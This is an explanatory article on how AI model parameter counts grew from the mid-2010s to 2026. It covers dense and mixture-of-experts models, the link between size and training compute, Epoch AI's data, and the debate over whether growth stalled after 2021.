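# The growth of AI model size since the mid-2010s, and whether it has slowed

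## What a parameter count measures

The size of an AI model is the number of parameters it contains, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The largest models had millions of parameters in the mid-2010s and more than a trillion by 2021–2023. Published counts then stayed near one to two trillion for several years, while leading developers stopped disclosing theirs. Some researchers and commentators think growth stalled in that period, others think developers chose smaller models for a time because they cost less to run, and others think growth resumed in 2026. Part of the disagreement is about what to count, since a modern model can have two parameter counts that differ by a factor of thirty.

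In a lecture example from the University of British Columbia, three inputs feed four artificial neurons, which feed two more. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and one further number (its bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. The first four neurons have three weights each, the last two have four each, and all six have a bias, so the network has 12 + 8 + 6 = 26 parameters. Training starts from arbitrary values for all 26 and, with each example, adjusts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error.

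The parameter count grows faster than the network's width. Doubling the inputs, neurons and outputs to six, eight and four gives 48 + 32 weights and 12 biases, or 92 parameters, about three and a half times the original 26.

Language models apply the same principle on a far larger scale. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and nearly all use an architecture called the transformer. Its layers contain an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the dimensions of the original 2017 transformer in its guide *Estimation*. Each feed-forward block took in 1,024 numbers, expanded them to 4,096 and reduced them to 1,024 again, which requires 2 × 1,024 × 4,096 weights, or about 8.4 million. The model had twelve such blocks,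 so they held roughly 100 million of its 213 million parameters. The University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* gives a similar breakdown for a typical mid-sized model, with about half the parameters in the feed-forward layers, 38% in attention, and most of the rest in the table that turns tokens into numbers.

The memory needed to store a model's parameters depends on how many there are and how many bits each one takes. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which fill 350 gigabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) gives 700 gigabytes for the same model, which corresponds to 32 bits per parameter.

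### Dense models and mixtures of experts

GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. Many later models are mixtures of experts. In these, a layer has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of a single one. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token through only a few of them. Such a model has both total parameters, which are all those it stores, and active parameters, which are those it uses to process one token. Sparsity is the ratio of total to active parameters.

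DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how far total and active parameter counts can differ. It is an open-weight model, so its parameters are published and anyone can check its size. DeepSeek's model card lists 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, a sparsity of about 33. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a model with 61 layers. Each layer has 384 experts, from which a router picks six per token, plus one shared expert that every token uses. An expert consists of three grids of weights, each 7,168 by 3,072, for a total of about 66 million parameters. The 385 experts in each of the 61 layers together hold 1.55 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. The seven experts per layer that a given token uses hold only 28 billion.

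*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) treats the number of parameters and the computation per example as two separate dimensions of a model's capacity. In a dense model the two are tied together, while a mixture of experts lets a developer add parameters with little change in computation per example. All the parameters must still be stored, because the next token may use different experts. According to Epoch AI, a mixture of experts is more efficient to run than a dense model with the same total parameter count, but less efficient than a dense model with the same active count. By that rule, V4 Pro costs less to run than a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would, but more than one with 49 billion.

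Even for an open-weight model, the published figure can mislead. DeepSeek stores V4 Pro's experts at 4 bits per parameter and most of the rest at 8, so the model takes up roughly 0.8 terabytes instead of the 3.2 it would need at 16 bits. On Hugging Face, which hosts the files, DeepSeek's collection shows 862 billion parameters for V4 Pro but 1.6 trillion for the base version, the same model before its later training, probably because the automatic counter tallies 8-bit storage slots, each of which can hold two 4-bit parameters. For the updated version of August 2026, NVIDIA lists 1.65 trillion, including an attached module that speeds up text generation, while the developer's own card gives 1.7 trillion, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Differences of a few percent do not matter for a ten-year trend, but confusing 862 billion with 1.6 trillion, or either with 49 billion,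 does.

A parameter count also doesn't measure ability. V4 Flash, the smaller model in the same family, has 284 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, compared with 671 billion and 37 billion for DeepSeek's earlier V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the base version of Flash still outperforms that of V3.2 on most benchmarks in the company's own tests, which the company attributes to better architecture, data and training. The effect of size is clearer within the V4 family, where the models are built and trained in nearly the same way. On a test of short factual questions, the base version of Pro scores 55.2 and that of Flash scores 30.1.

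### From size to training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. For language models there is a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter needed to train on one token. The forward pass, which processes the token, takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or four. Epoch AI and *UberWeb* (2026), a study of training data, both use the rule in this form, and *UberWeb* also uses the active parameter count for mixture-of-experts models.

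DeepSeek trained V4 Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, the training compute was about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 33 times too much.

The rule is only approximate. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), leaves out the attention operation because it typically took less than 10% of the compute in the models the paper covers. The rule also describes only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model writes answers and training rewards the better ones, so writing the answers adds to the compute used for training. For one common method, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a total of 8 operations per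 parameter for each token the model writes, or 10 if a second copy of the model serves as a reference. The figure for V4 Pro above therefore covers only its pretraining.

Training compute depends on the product of parameters and training tokens, so models of very different sizes can use the same amount. The standard example is *Gopher* and *Chinchilla*, two dense models from DeepMind. According to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 325 billion training tokens, Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, and their training compute was almost equal. Fitted formulas called scaling laws estimate which split gives the better model. The table compares the two with GPT-3 and three mixtures of experts, including Trinity Large, an open model from the comparison in *UberWeb*.

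| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 1 | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 280 billion | 1 | 0.3 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1 | 1.3 trillion | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 31 | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
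| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22 | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Between GPT-3 and V4 Pro, training compute rose about 31-fold, total parameters ninefold, and training tokens 110-fold. Active parameters fell by almost three quarters, so a reader who looked only at that count would conclude that models had shrunk.

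Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's figures, found in January 2025 that since 2010 parameters had doubled about once a year, training data every nine to ten months and training compute about every six months. These rates are roughly consistent if compute grows with the product of parameters and data. Parameters double once a year and data about 1.3 times, so their product doubles about 2.3 times a year, or once every five months. This calculation works only when active and total parameters grow at the same rate, and sparsity lets total parameters grow faster.

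### Which models enter the trend

Most charts of model size draw on Epoch AI's database, so its rules of selection shape the trend. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, the database holds 3,731 models, of which 1,128 count as notable. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out the tests, and passing any one of them is enough:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is more
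- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a recognised benchmark or other task of genuine interest
- historical significance

Epoch AI's staff can also add a model at their discretion if it seems equally notable. The FAQ on its database page still lists an older threshold of 1,000 citations.

Epoch AI's "notable" category is much wider than "frontier", which usually refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Epoch AI applies its own frontier label to models that ranked in the top five by training compute when they were released. The notable list also includes systems that play video games or forecast the weather, many of them small. However, when a model family comes in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers the version that used the most compute, which raises the typical recorded size.

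The parameter field in Epoch AI's database gives a model's total number of learnable weights and biases, including those in every expert of a mixture-of-experts model. Epoch AI uses the developer's figure where it can. Otherwise it adds up the layers from a description of the architecture, or loads the model's code and counts the parameters. Without a description or code, it often has no figure. The field is filled for 2,377 models, or 64%. Epoch AI can roughly infer training compute, but not size, from a model's benchmark scores. A closed model available only as a service can therefore appear on the compute chart but not the size chart.

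Each entry also has a confidence label, which describes the least certain of its values for compute, parameters and data. There is a 90% probability that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the listed one for "confident" entries, a factor of 10 for "likely" entries and a factor of 31 for "speculative" entries. If the parameter count is the least certain value, the 90% range for a speculative entry of one trillion parameters is about 32 billion to 31 trillion.

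A line fitted through all these points tracks the size of the typical notable model, which can grow while the record stays the same. Suppose three notable models appear each year, with 1, 10 and 1,000 billion parameters in the first year, 10, 100 and 1,000 billion in the second, and 100, 300 and 1,000 billion in the third. The middle model grows thirtyfold over this period while the largest stays the same size. The record can also rise while the typical model stays the same size, if one very sparse model has far more parameters than any other. Our World in Data's yearly doubling is a trend in the typical model, so it does not show whether the largest models kept growing. The same article gives the highest count then on record as 1.6 trillion parameters, for a model called QMoE.

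### Exponential, linear and flat growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each period, and linearly when it increases by the same amount. It is flat when it does not change. The table shows three hypothetical series that each start at 100 billion parameters.

| Growth | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | On a logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
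| Exponential (doubles each year) | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | straight rising line |
| Linear (adds 100 each year) | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | rising curve that becomes less and less steep |
| Flat | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | horizontal line |

Charts of model size almost always use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters is as tall as the step from 100 billion to 1 trillion. On a linear scale, every model before about 2020 would appear along the bottom edge.

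On a logarithmic scale, linear growth looks like it is slowing down. The linear series adds 100 billion parameters every year, but on the chart its fourth step, from 400 to 500 billion, is only a third as tall as its first, from 100 to 200 billion. A line that flattens may therefore mean that growth has stopped, or only that it is no longer exponential. A line that stays straight but rises less steeply means that growth is still exponential, with a longer doubling time. These three cases are hard to tell apart by eye over a few years. On a chart that runs from one million to ten trillion parameters, the distance from one trillion to two trillion is only about 4% of the height.

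## How model size grew from the mid-2010s to GPT-4

In the mid-2010s a large AI model had tens or hundreds of millions of parameters. By May 2020 the largest dense language model had 175 billion, and in January 2021 Google described a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion. The usual figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is about 1.8 trillion, but OpenAI has never confirmed it. The counts below are total parameters.

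| Model | Date | Developer | Parameters | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (images) | September 2014 | University of Oxford | 138 million | dense |
| Transformer (translation) | June 2017 | Google | 213 million | dense |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | OpenAI | 117 million | dense |
| BERT | October 2018 | Google | 340 million | dense |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | dense |
| T5-XXL | October 2019 | Google | 11 billion | dense |
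| Turing-NLG | February 2020 | Microsoft | 17 billion | dense |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | dense |
| Switch-C | January 2021 | Google | 1.6 trillion | mixture of experts |
| M6-10T | October 2021 | Alibaba | 10 trillion | mixture of experts |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 billion | dense |
| PaLM | April 2022 | Google | 540 billion | dense |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI | about 1.8 trillion (unconfirmed) | probably mixture of experts |

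### From the transformer to GPT-3

The first transformers were not unusually large. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented a translation system in two main versions, with 65 million and 213 million parameters. Among the sizes tested, larger versions translated better. On BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, a version with 28 million parameters scored 24.5, the 65-million version 25.8 and the 213-million version 26.4, although the largest also trained for three times as many steps.

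OpenAI trained GPT-1, a transformer, to predict the next word in ordinary text, then adapted it to particular tasks. It had 117 million parameters and took a month to train on eight GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run. OpenAI listed this computing requirement as a drawback and described the model as large compared with earlier work. Google's BERT came four months later in two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million parameters (*BERT*, 2018). OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of GPT-1, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. OpenAI initially withheld the full model because it feared misuse, but it published the parameter count.

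Over the next year, NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft raised the record for dense language models to 8, 11 and then 17 billion parameters. GPT-3 raised it tenfold. Each earlier increase had improved results, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* presents the jump to GPT-3 as a test of whether size would also help a model learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. On average across 42 benchmarks, the larger models did better and gained more from the examples.

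From GPT-1 to GPT-3, the parameter count rose about 1,500-fold in just under two years, or roughly 40-fold a year, doubling every two months or a little more. This was somewhat faster than the general pace, because GPT-1 was smaller than the larger transformer of the year before, which had 213 million parameters. From that model to GPT-3, the count rose about 820-fold in three years, doubling every three to four months.

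### Why growth was so fast

Before 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a running summary. They need the summary after token 99 before they can compute the one after token 100, so much of a GPU's capacity to do thousands of calculations at once goes unused. As the tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text.

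Each layer of a transformer compares all the tokens in a passage with one another at the same time, instead of keeping a running summary. Extra numbers attached to each token record its position. Vaswani and colleagues calculated that the number of steps a layer must do one after another stays constant however long the passage is. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so a passage twice as long needs four times as many. This trade-off was worthwhile for the short passages of the time, and it meant that developers with more chips could use them.

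Companies were also willing to pay for more chips. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected training compute for 123 milestone systems. They found that a separate group of models emerged in late 2015, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, and used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the same date. Large corporations trained these models, and their larger budgets presumably made this possible. The larger 2017 transformer took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and GPT-3 took about 13,000 times as much. Chips that double in performance every two years would explain only a factor of three over that period.

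In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as its size, data and compute increase. They concluded that the best use of a given training budget was to train a large model on relatively little text. Developers followed this advice. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, has 60% more parameters than GPT-3 but was trained on about the same amount of text. DeepMind overturned the advice in 2022 with Chinchilla.

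GPT-2 and T5 came before the 2020 result, which turned a pattern researchers had already noticed into a forecast. That forecast made it easier to justify a much more expensive model. OpenAI had already written in February 2019 that it expected further gains from more compute and data.

### The trillion-parameter models of 2021

Dense models take more computation per example to train as they grow. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) wanted to add parameters while keeping that computation constant. Earlier mixtures of experts had sent each token to at least two experts, because researchers thought the router could learn only by comparing them. Fedus and colleagues sent each token to just one, which reduced communication between chips and gave better results for the same computation.

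The largest Switch Transformer, Switch-C, has 2,048 experts in each expert layer and 1.6 trillion parameters. It needs about 0.9 trillion operations to process one training sequence, compared with 6.3 trillion for T5-XXL, Google's dense model with 11 billion parameters. By that measure, Switch-C uses about as much computation per token as a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2.

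The extra parameters helped. With the same compute budget, Switch-C reached a given pretraining loss four times as fast as T5-XXL. But Switch-XXL, a smaller model in the same paper, outperformed Switch-C. It has only 395 billion parameters but uses seven times as much computation per sequence. After equal numbers of training steps, its loss was lower (1.008 against 1.043), and it scored 89.6 against 87.7 on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. In these comparisons, having four times as many parameters did not make up for Switch-C's lower computation per sequence. Fedus and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand how quality after fine-tuning depended on parameters and on computation per token.

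In October 2021, Lin, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba described a much larger model in *M6-10T*. It had 48 layers, each with 10,240 experts. Each expert had two 1,024-by-9,984 grids of weights, which together held about 20 million parameters, so the experts alone held 10 trillion. The team trained the model in ten days on 512 GPUs.

This was possible because the model was much smaller for part of the training. In the first stage, all 48 layers shared a single set of weights, which cut the number of distinct parameters to about 210 billion, and each training step took 14 seconds. The team then copied those weights into 48 separate layers and continued training. The full model did not fit in the GPUs' memory, so the system kept part of it in ordinary computer memory and moved it back and forth, and each step took about 180 seconds. At those speeds, roughly 11,000 of the run's 15,000 steps must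 have been in the first stage, leaving about 4,000 for training ten trillion separate parameters.

M6-10T also received little training in total. It was trained for ten days on 512 GPUs, or 14 GPU-years, while Lin and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took around 300. M6-10T therefore used about a twentieth of GPT-3's GPU time, though it had 57 times as many parameters.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the team used its two-stage method on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. With limited training, the model was worse at predicting text than an ordinary model with 350 million parameters. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 23.6, compared with 16.6 for the smaller model. Longer training lowered this to 16.5, but the larger model remained slightly worse at summarising articles.

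Lin and colleagues reported only how well M6-10T predicted text from Alibaba's own collection. On that text, it learned more from each example than a one-trillion-parameter predecessor, but they left open whether this would make it better at real tasks. *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese technology publication TMTPost, says M6's ability did not match its ten trillion parameters and rates it below today's small open models. The article cites no test scores, but the training figures make its judgement plausible.

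M6-10T is therefore a poor basis for a trend in frontier model size, and Switch-C is only a little better. The size of the largest dense model grew slowly over the same period. Megatron-Turing NLG reached 530 billion parameters in October 2021, and PaLM reached 540 billion six months later. PaLM came almost two years after GPT-3 and had about three times as many parameters, a doubling time of about 14 months.

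### Epoch AI's 2022 study and the parameter gap

The most detailed study of this period is Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, July 2022). It gathered the parameter counts of 238 notable models from the 1950s to 2022, using only the largest model from each paper, and fitted exponential trends to different periods and size groups.

| Period and group | Models | Growth per year | Doubling time |
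|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2018, all | 109 | about 1.2-fold | about 40 months |
| 2018–2022, all | 129 | about 8-fold | about 4 months |
| 2018–2022, below 20 billion | 102 | about 3-fold | 8 months |
| 2018–2022, above 70 billion | 27 | no trend found | – |

Growth clearly accelerated in 2018, but the four-month doubling time is less certain. A single trend line explains only 31% of the variation in size after 2018. It also combines two developments: the size of most models was doubling every eight months, and a separate group of much larger models appeared in 2020. The acceleration was mainly in language models. Image models grew more moderately, and the growth of game-playing systems slowed.

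Training compute had jumped in 2015, about three years before model size did. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects a shift of interest towards language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use. AlphaGo and its successors had fairly small networks but used enormous amounts of compute to play practice games.

The 27 largest models matter most for judging whether growth has slowed. The best-fitting line through them is almost flat, but the range of estimates runs from a fall of 60% a year to a rise of nearly 60%. The group has too few models over too short a period to distinguish no growth from growth of 50% a year, but the estimates do rule out anything like the full sample's eightfold yearly growth. The language models in the group appeared to shrink, but only because some of the earliest were large mixture-of-experts models such as Switch-C. Without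 those, the trend looked flat.

The researcher Derek Jones was the first to notice the gap between the two groups, which Villalobos and colleagues call the parameter gap. Many models had fewer than 20 billion parameters and a good number had more than 70 billion, but hardly any fell in between. To check whether this was chance, Villalobos and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets in which size grew exponentially with random scatter. They put the probability of a gap this wide at about 1 in 100,000, or 2% for language models alone. The few models in the gap included a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model that did not meet the criteria for the dataset, and mid-sized versions of some developers' larger models.

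Villalobos and colleagues favour two explanations, the first of which is about hardware. Training a model takes several times as much memory as storing its parameters, so a single GPU of the time could train a model of only one or two billion parameters, and the 8 or 16 GPUs in one machine could manage about 20 billion. Anything larger had to be split across machines with slower connections between them, which meant rewriting a good deal of code. Once a team had done this work, it might as well build a model far above 20 billion. The threshold existed, but practitioners who corresponded with the researchers did not mention it as a major factor in their decisions.

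Running a model had a similar threshold, since one GPU could hold 20 billion parameters but not 40 billion. EleutherAI, a research collective, gave this as its reason for stopping at 20 billion. Meta released OPT-175B to widen access to large models, even though running it took 16 GPUs.

The other explanation is competition. GPT-3 was ten times the size of any earlier dense language model, so a developer who wanted to beat it at writing text had to build something of similar size or find a better method. A team with a different aim, such as generating Arabic text or testing a new training technique, had little reason to pay for more than 20 billion parameters. The models fit this explanation fairly well, since most of those above the gap set records for generating English or Chinese, while those below it were more varied. But Word2Vec, an earlier system that represents words as lists of numbers,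 had also been about ten times larger than its predecessors, and no gap followed. Villalobos and colleagues considered competition the better supported of the two explanations, but they were not confident that it accounted for the whole gap.

They rejected two other explanations. Supercomputers could not explain the gap, because developers on both sides of it mostly used chips that anyone could rent. The divide between rich companies and poorer laboratories could not explain it either, because large companies also trained small models but still trained none in the gap. The gap had already narrowed by almost half on a logarithmic scale when the study appeared, and they expected it to disappear within a couple of years.

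### GPT-4's unconfirmed size

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI had published GPT-2's parameter count even while withholding the model, but it sold access to GPT-4 without disclosing the count. According to the review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), the company's documentation has since become more scattered, with system cards, launch posts and model pages in place of a full research paper.

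Early outside estimates of GPT-4's size varied enormously. In the month of GPT-4's release, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) applied the 2020 scaling laws to a performance curve in OpenAI's report and estimated about 17 trillion parameters. A model that size would have needed about 28 trillion training tokens, roughly 60 times as many as were available for GPT-3. Partly for that reason, the paper suggests that GPT-4 was more likely a mixture of experts.

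The figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 comes from a leak later in 2023, which also described a mixture of experts. Researchers use it because no better estimate is available. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) uses it as GPT-4's size without qualification. It is a reasonable working estimate, but much weaker evidence than the published counts for GPT-3 or PaLM.

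If the figure for GPT-4 is right, parameters grew about tenfold in the two years and nine months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or 2.3-fold a year. That is a doubling every ten months, compared with every two months or slightly longer between GPT-1 and GPT-3. GPT-3 is dense, so if GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, active parameters grew by less than tenfold.

The slowdown within the GPT series does not depend on the leak being accurate. If GPT-4 were half the leaked size, the doubling time would be about 14 months, and if it were twice the leaked size, about 8 months. Even with the early guess of 17 trillion parameters, the doubling time would be 5 months, more than twice as long as between GPT-1 and GPT-3.

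## The view that growth has stalled since 2021

The research firm Omdia has argued since at least 2024 that the largest AI models have barely grown since 2021. Its spring 2026 study estimated that frontier models' parameter counts had grown about 5% a year since 2021, a rate at which doubling takes 14 years. Between 2019 and 2021 they had grown more than a hundredfold, doubling every three to four months. Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* summarises the study and quotes its analyst, Alexander Harrowell.

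Growth in model size has almost certainly slowed a great deal since 2021, though it is less certain that it has nearly stopped. In April 2021 the chip analyst Linley Gwennap said that language models were growing about 40-fold a year, according to IET's *Smaller chips, bigger packages, even bigger headaches*. Google's Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021. If the record had only doubled each year from there, it would have reached about 51 trillion by January 2026, but no leading developer had published a count anywhere near that.

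### Stanford's figures and the end of disclosure

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), similarly reports that the parameter counts of notable models rose strongly until 2022 and then flattened, staying near one trillion for three years. The previous year's edition, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, described counts as having risen sharply since the early 2010s and mentioned no flattening. Both editions use Epoch AI's database. HAI took the data for the 2026 edition on 12 February 2026, too early to include most models from that year, when published counts rose above two trillion.

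"Near one trillion" is also a loose description. In the same list of findings, Stanford HAI writes that xAI's Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters as OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion. That implies that Grok 4, released in 2025, has about 2.9 trillion parameters.

Training compute kept rising while reported parameter counts stayed flat. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at about fivefold a year, or about 3,000-fold over five years. GPT-3 was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, and Stanford HAI puts recent leading models at tens of trillions, so more training text accounts for roughly a hundredfold increase. The remaining factor of about 30 has to come from more active parameters, repeated use of the same text, or later training such as reinforcement learning. This calculation is rough because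 compute figures for closed models are themselves estimates, but it suggests that total parameter counts don't capture all the growth in training.

The flat line also leaves out many of the most important models. OpenAI stopped publishing parameter counts with GPT-4 in March 2023. According to Stanford HAI, by 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were withholding parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. These three companies produced 38 of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI recorded for 2025. Not all 38 are large or closed, but they include many of the most capable models.

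Stanford HAI itself warns that the flattening probably understates actual growth, and changes in disclosure support this. In early 2021 leading developers still published their parameter counts, so the largest published count was probably equal or close to the true maximum. Some developers have since stopped publishing theirs, so the largest published count could now be below the true maximum, but it can't be above it. The undisclosed models may also be smaller than the published ones, in which case the published record is correct.

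### Omdia's explanation

Omdia does not think AI research has stagnated. Harrowell points out that earlier slowdowns in model growth usually came with "AI winters", periods such as the 1980s when the field ran into fundamental difficulties and lost funding. Nothing like that has happened this time. The market for AI chips in data centres grew from just under $10 billion in 2022 to $78 billion in 2024, according to Omdia's August 2024 forecast, described in EP&T Magazine's *AI data centre chip demand to reach $151B in 2029* (2024). Stanford HAI estimates that global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Developers could evidently pay for larger models, so Omdia looks for reasons they might not have needed them.

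Its main answer in 2026 is the rise of agents, AI models that work through a task in several steps using software tools. With these tools, a model can search for facts instead of storing them in its parameters, and run a program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. Most tools run on ordinary processors (CPUs) rather than the GPUs that run the model, so Harrowell describes agents as trading expensive GPU work for cheaper CPU work. He expects data centres to move towards one CPU for every GPU. Agents also need long context windows, which let the model take in a lot of text at once, because every instruction and every tool's output passes through the model. Omdia expects this to increase demand for memory and fast storage.

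Agents might explain why models stayed the same size in 2025, but they came into wide use years too late to explain why growth slowed in 2021. Developers can also give the same tools to a larger model, so using tools doesn't prevent them from increasing model size.

Omdia's other explanation, a shift to smaller and more specialised models, fits the dates better. In a 2025 e-book, Harrowell credits Meta's LLaMA models with starting this shift. He also cites Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, which outperforms its predecessor on key benchmarks although it activates only a tenth of its parameters. In August 2025 Omdia wrote that smaller, specialised models and better efficiency were slowing demand for AI computing, while new applications and reasoning models, which write many tokens before they answer, were increasing it. By spring 2026 it was reporting that the meaning of "small" had changed, with models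 of 7 to 14 billion parameters increasingly replacing those of around 100 million. It also saw growing use of midsized open models, partly to coordinate agents in systems such as OpenClaw.

Download figures from Hugging Face partly support this view. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20 billion in 2025, pulled up by a minority of much larger models. The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, so half of all downloads were still of models with about 400 million parameters or fewer.

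The same study found that newly created models were larger on average than downloaded ones, and that their average size was rising faster. It interprets this as a sign that developers were investing in larger models before most users had the hardware to run them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field had lost interest in size. People could be using more small models whether or not the largest models were still growing, so Omdia's evidence about small models can't establish that growth stalled, though it can explain a stall if there was one.

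### Altman's remark in April 2023

Supporters of this view can also cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. At an MIT event in April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, he said he thought the field was at "the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models". He added that developers would improve models in other ways. Meyer (2023), writing in *Fortune*, took this to mean that ever-bigger language models were not the future.

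In his full remarks, Altman predicted only that model size would matter less, not that it would stop increasing. VentureBeat's *OpenAI chief says age of giant AI models is ending* reports that he thought parameter counts might well continue to rise, but that people paid them far too much attention. He compared this attention to the race for higher clock speeds in computer chips in the 1990s and 2000s. Chips kept improving after that race ended, and few people now know or care about the clock speed of the chip in their phone. One alternative he mentioned was a system of several smaller models working together, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO sees 'end of an era' in number of parameters*.

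People disagreed at the time about Altman's reasons. VentureBeat suggested a GPU shortage might be one. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the rival developer Cohere, thought the reason was technical, and that developers had perhaps made models larger than necessary. OpenAI had also just stopped publishing parameter counts, which gave Altman a commercial reason to say they didn't matter. The remark is decent evidence of how a leading developer was thinking in early 2023, but not of what OpenAI or anyone else built afterwards.

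### How the 5% depends on the starting model

Omdia's announcement doesn't identify the models behind the 5% figure, but Switch Transformer is the obvious starting point. It had 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021, and growth of 5% a year from there gives just over 2 trillion in January 2026. That is close to the largest count a major developer had published for a general-purpose model by then. The model was Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, announced in April 2025, which has nearly 2 trillion parameters according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Growth from Switch Transformer to Behemoth was a little over 5% a year.

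Other starting models give very different results. The table shows the yearly growth needed to reach 2 trillion parameters in January 2026.

| Starting model | Starting date | Parameters | Growth per year to 2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, then the largest dense model | January 2021 | 175 billion | 63% |
| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | 5% |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | 3% |
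| M6-10T | October 2021 | 10 trillion | −32% |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | 42% |
| GPT-4 (unconfirmed) | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 4% |

None of these is an ideal baseline. GPT-3 and PaLM are dense and the Llama 4 models are mixtures of experts, so the rates of 63% and 42% partly reflect a change of design. Starting from Switch Transformer instead understates growth, because it was a research model that did very little computation per token. Total parameters show no growth between it and DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro does about 30 times as much computation per token.

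Omdia has also given different dates for the peak. In August 2024 Harrowell said that the biggest models had not grown since January 2021, the month of the Switch paper. In the 2025 e-book he wrote that no larger model had come out since GPT-4 in 2023. These statements conflict if the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is right, because the record would then have risen by about 12% after January 2021. Both could be true if GPT-4 was smaller than Switch. The news site Semafor had reported that GPT-4 had one trillion parameters, but that figure was also unconfirmed.

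The January 2021 date is wrong if taken literally. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) cites a June 2021 report on Wu Dao 2.0, a Chinese model with 1.75 trillion parameters, and Alibaba described the much larger M6-10T that October. Omdia could reasonably exclude M6-10T as a barely trained research model, but by the same standard it should hesitate to start from Switch.

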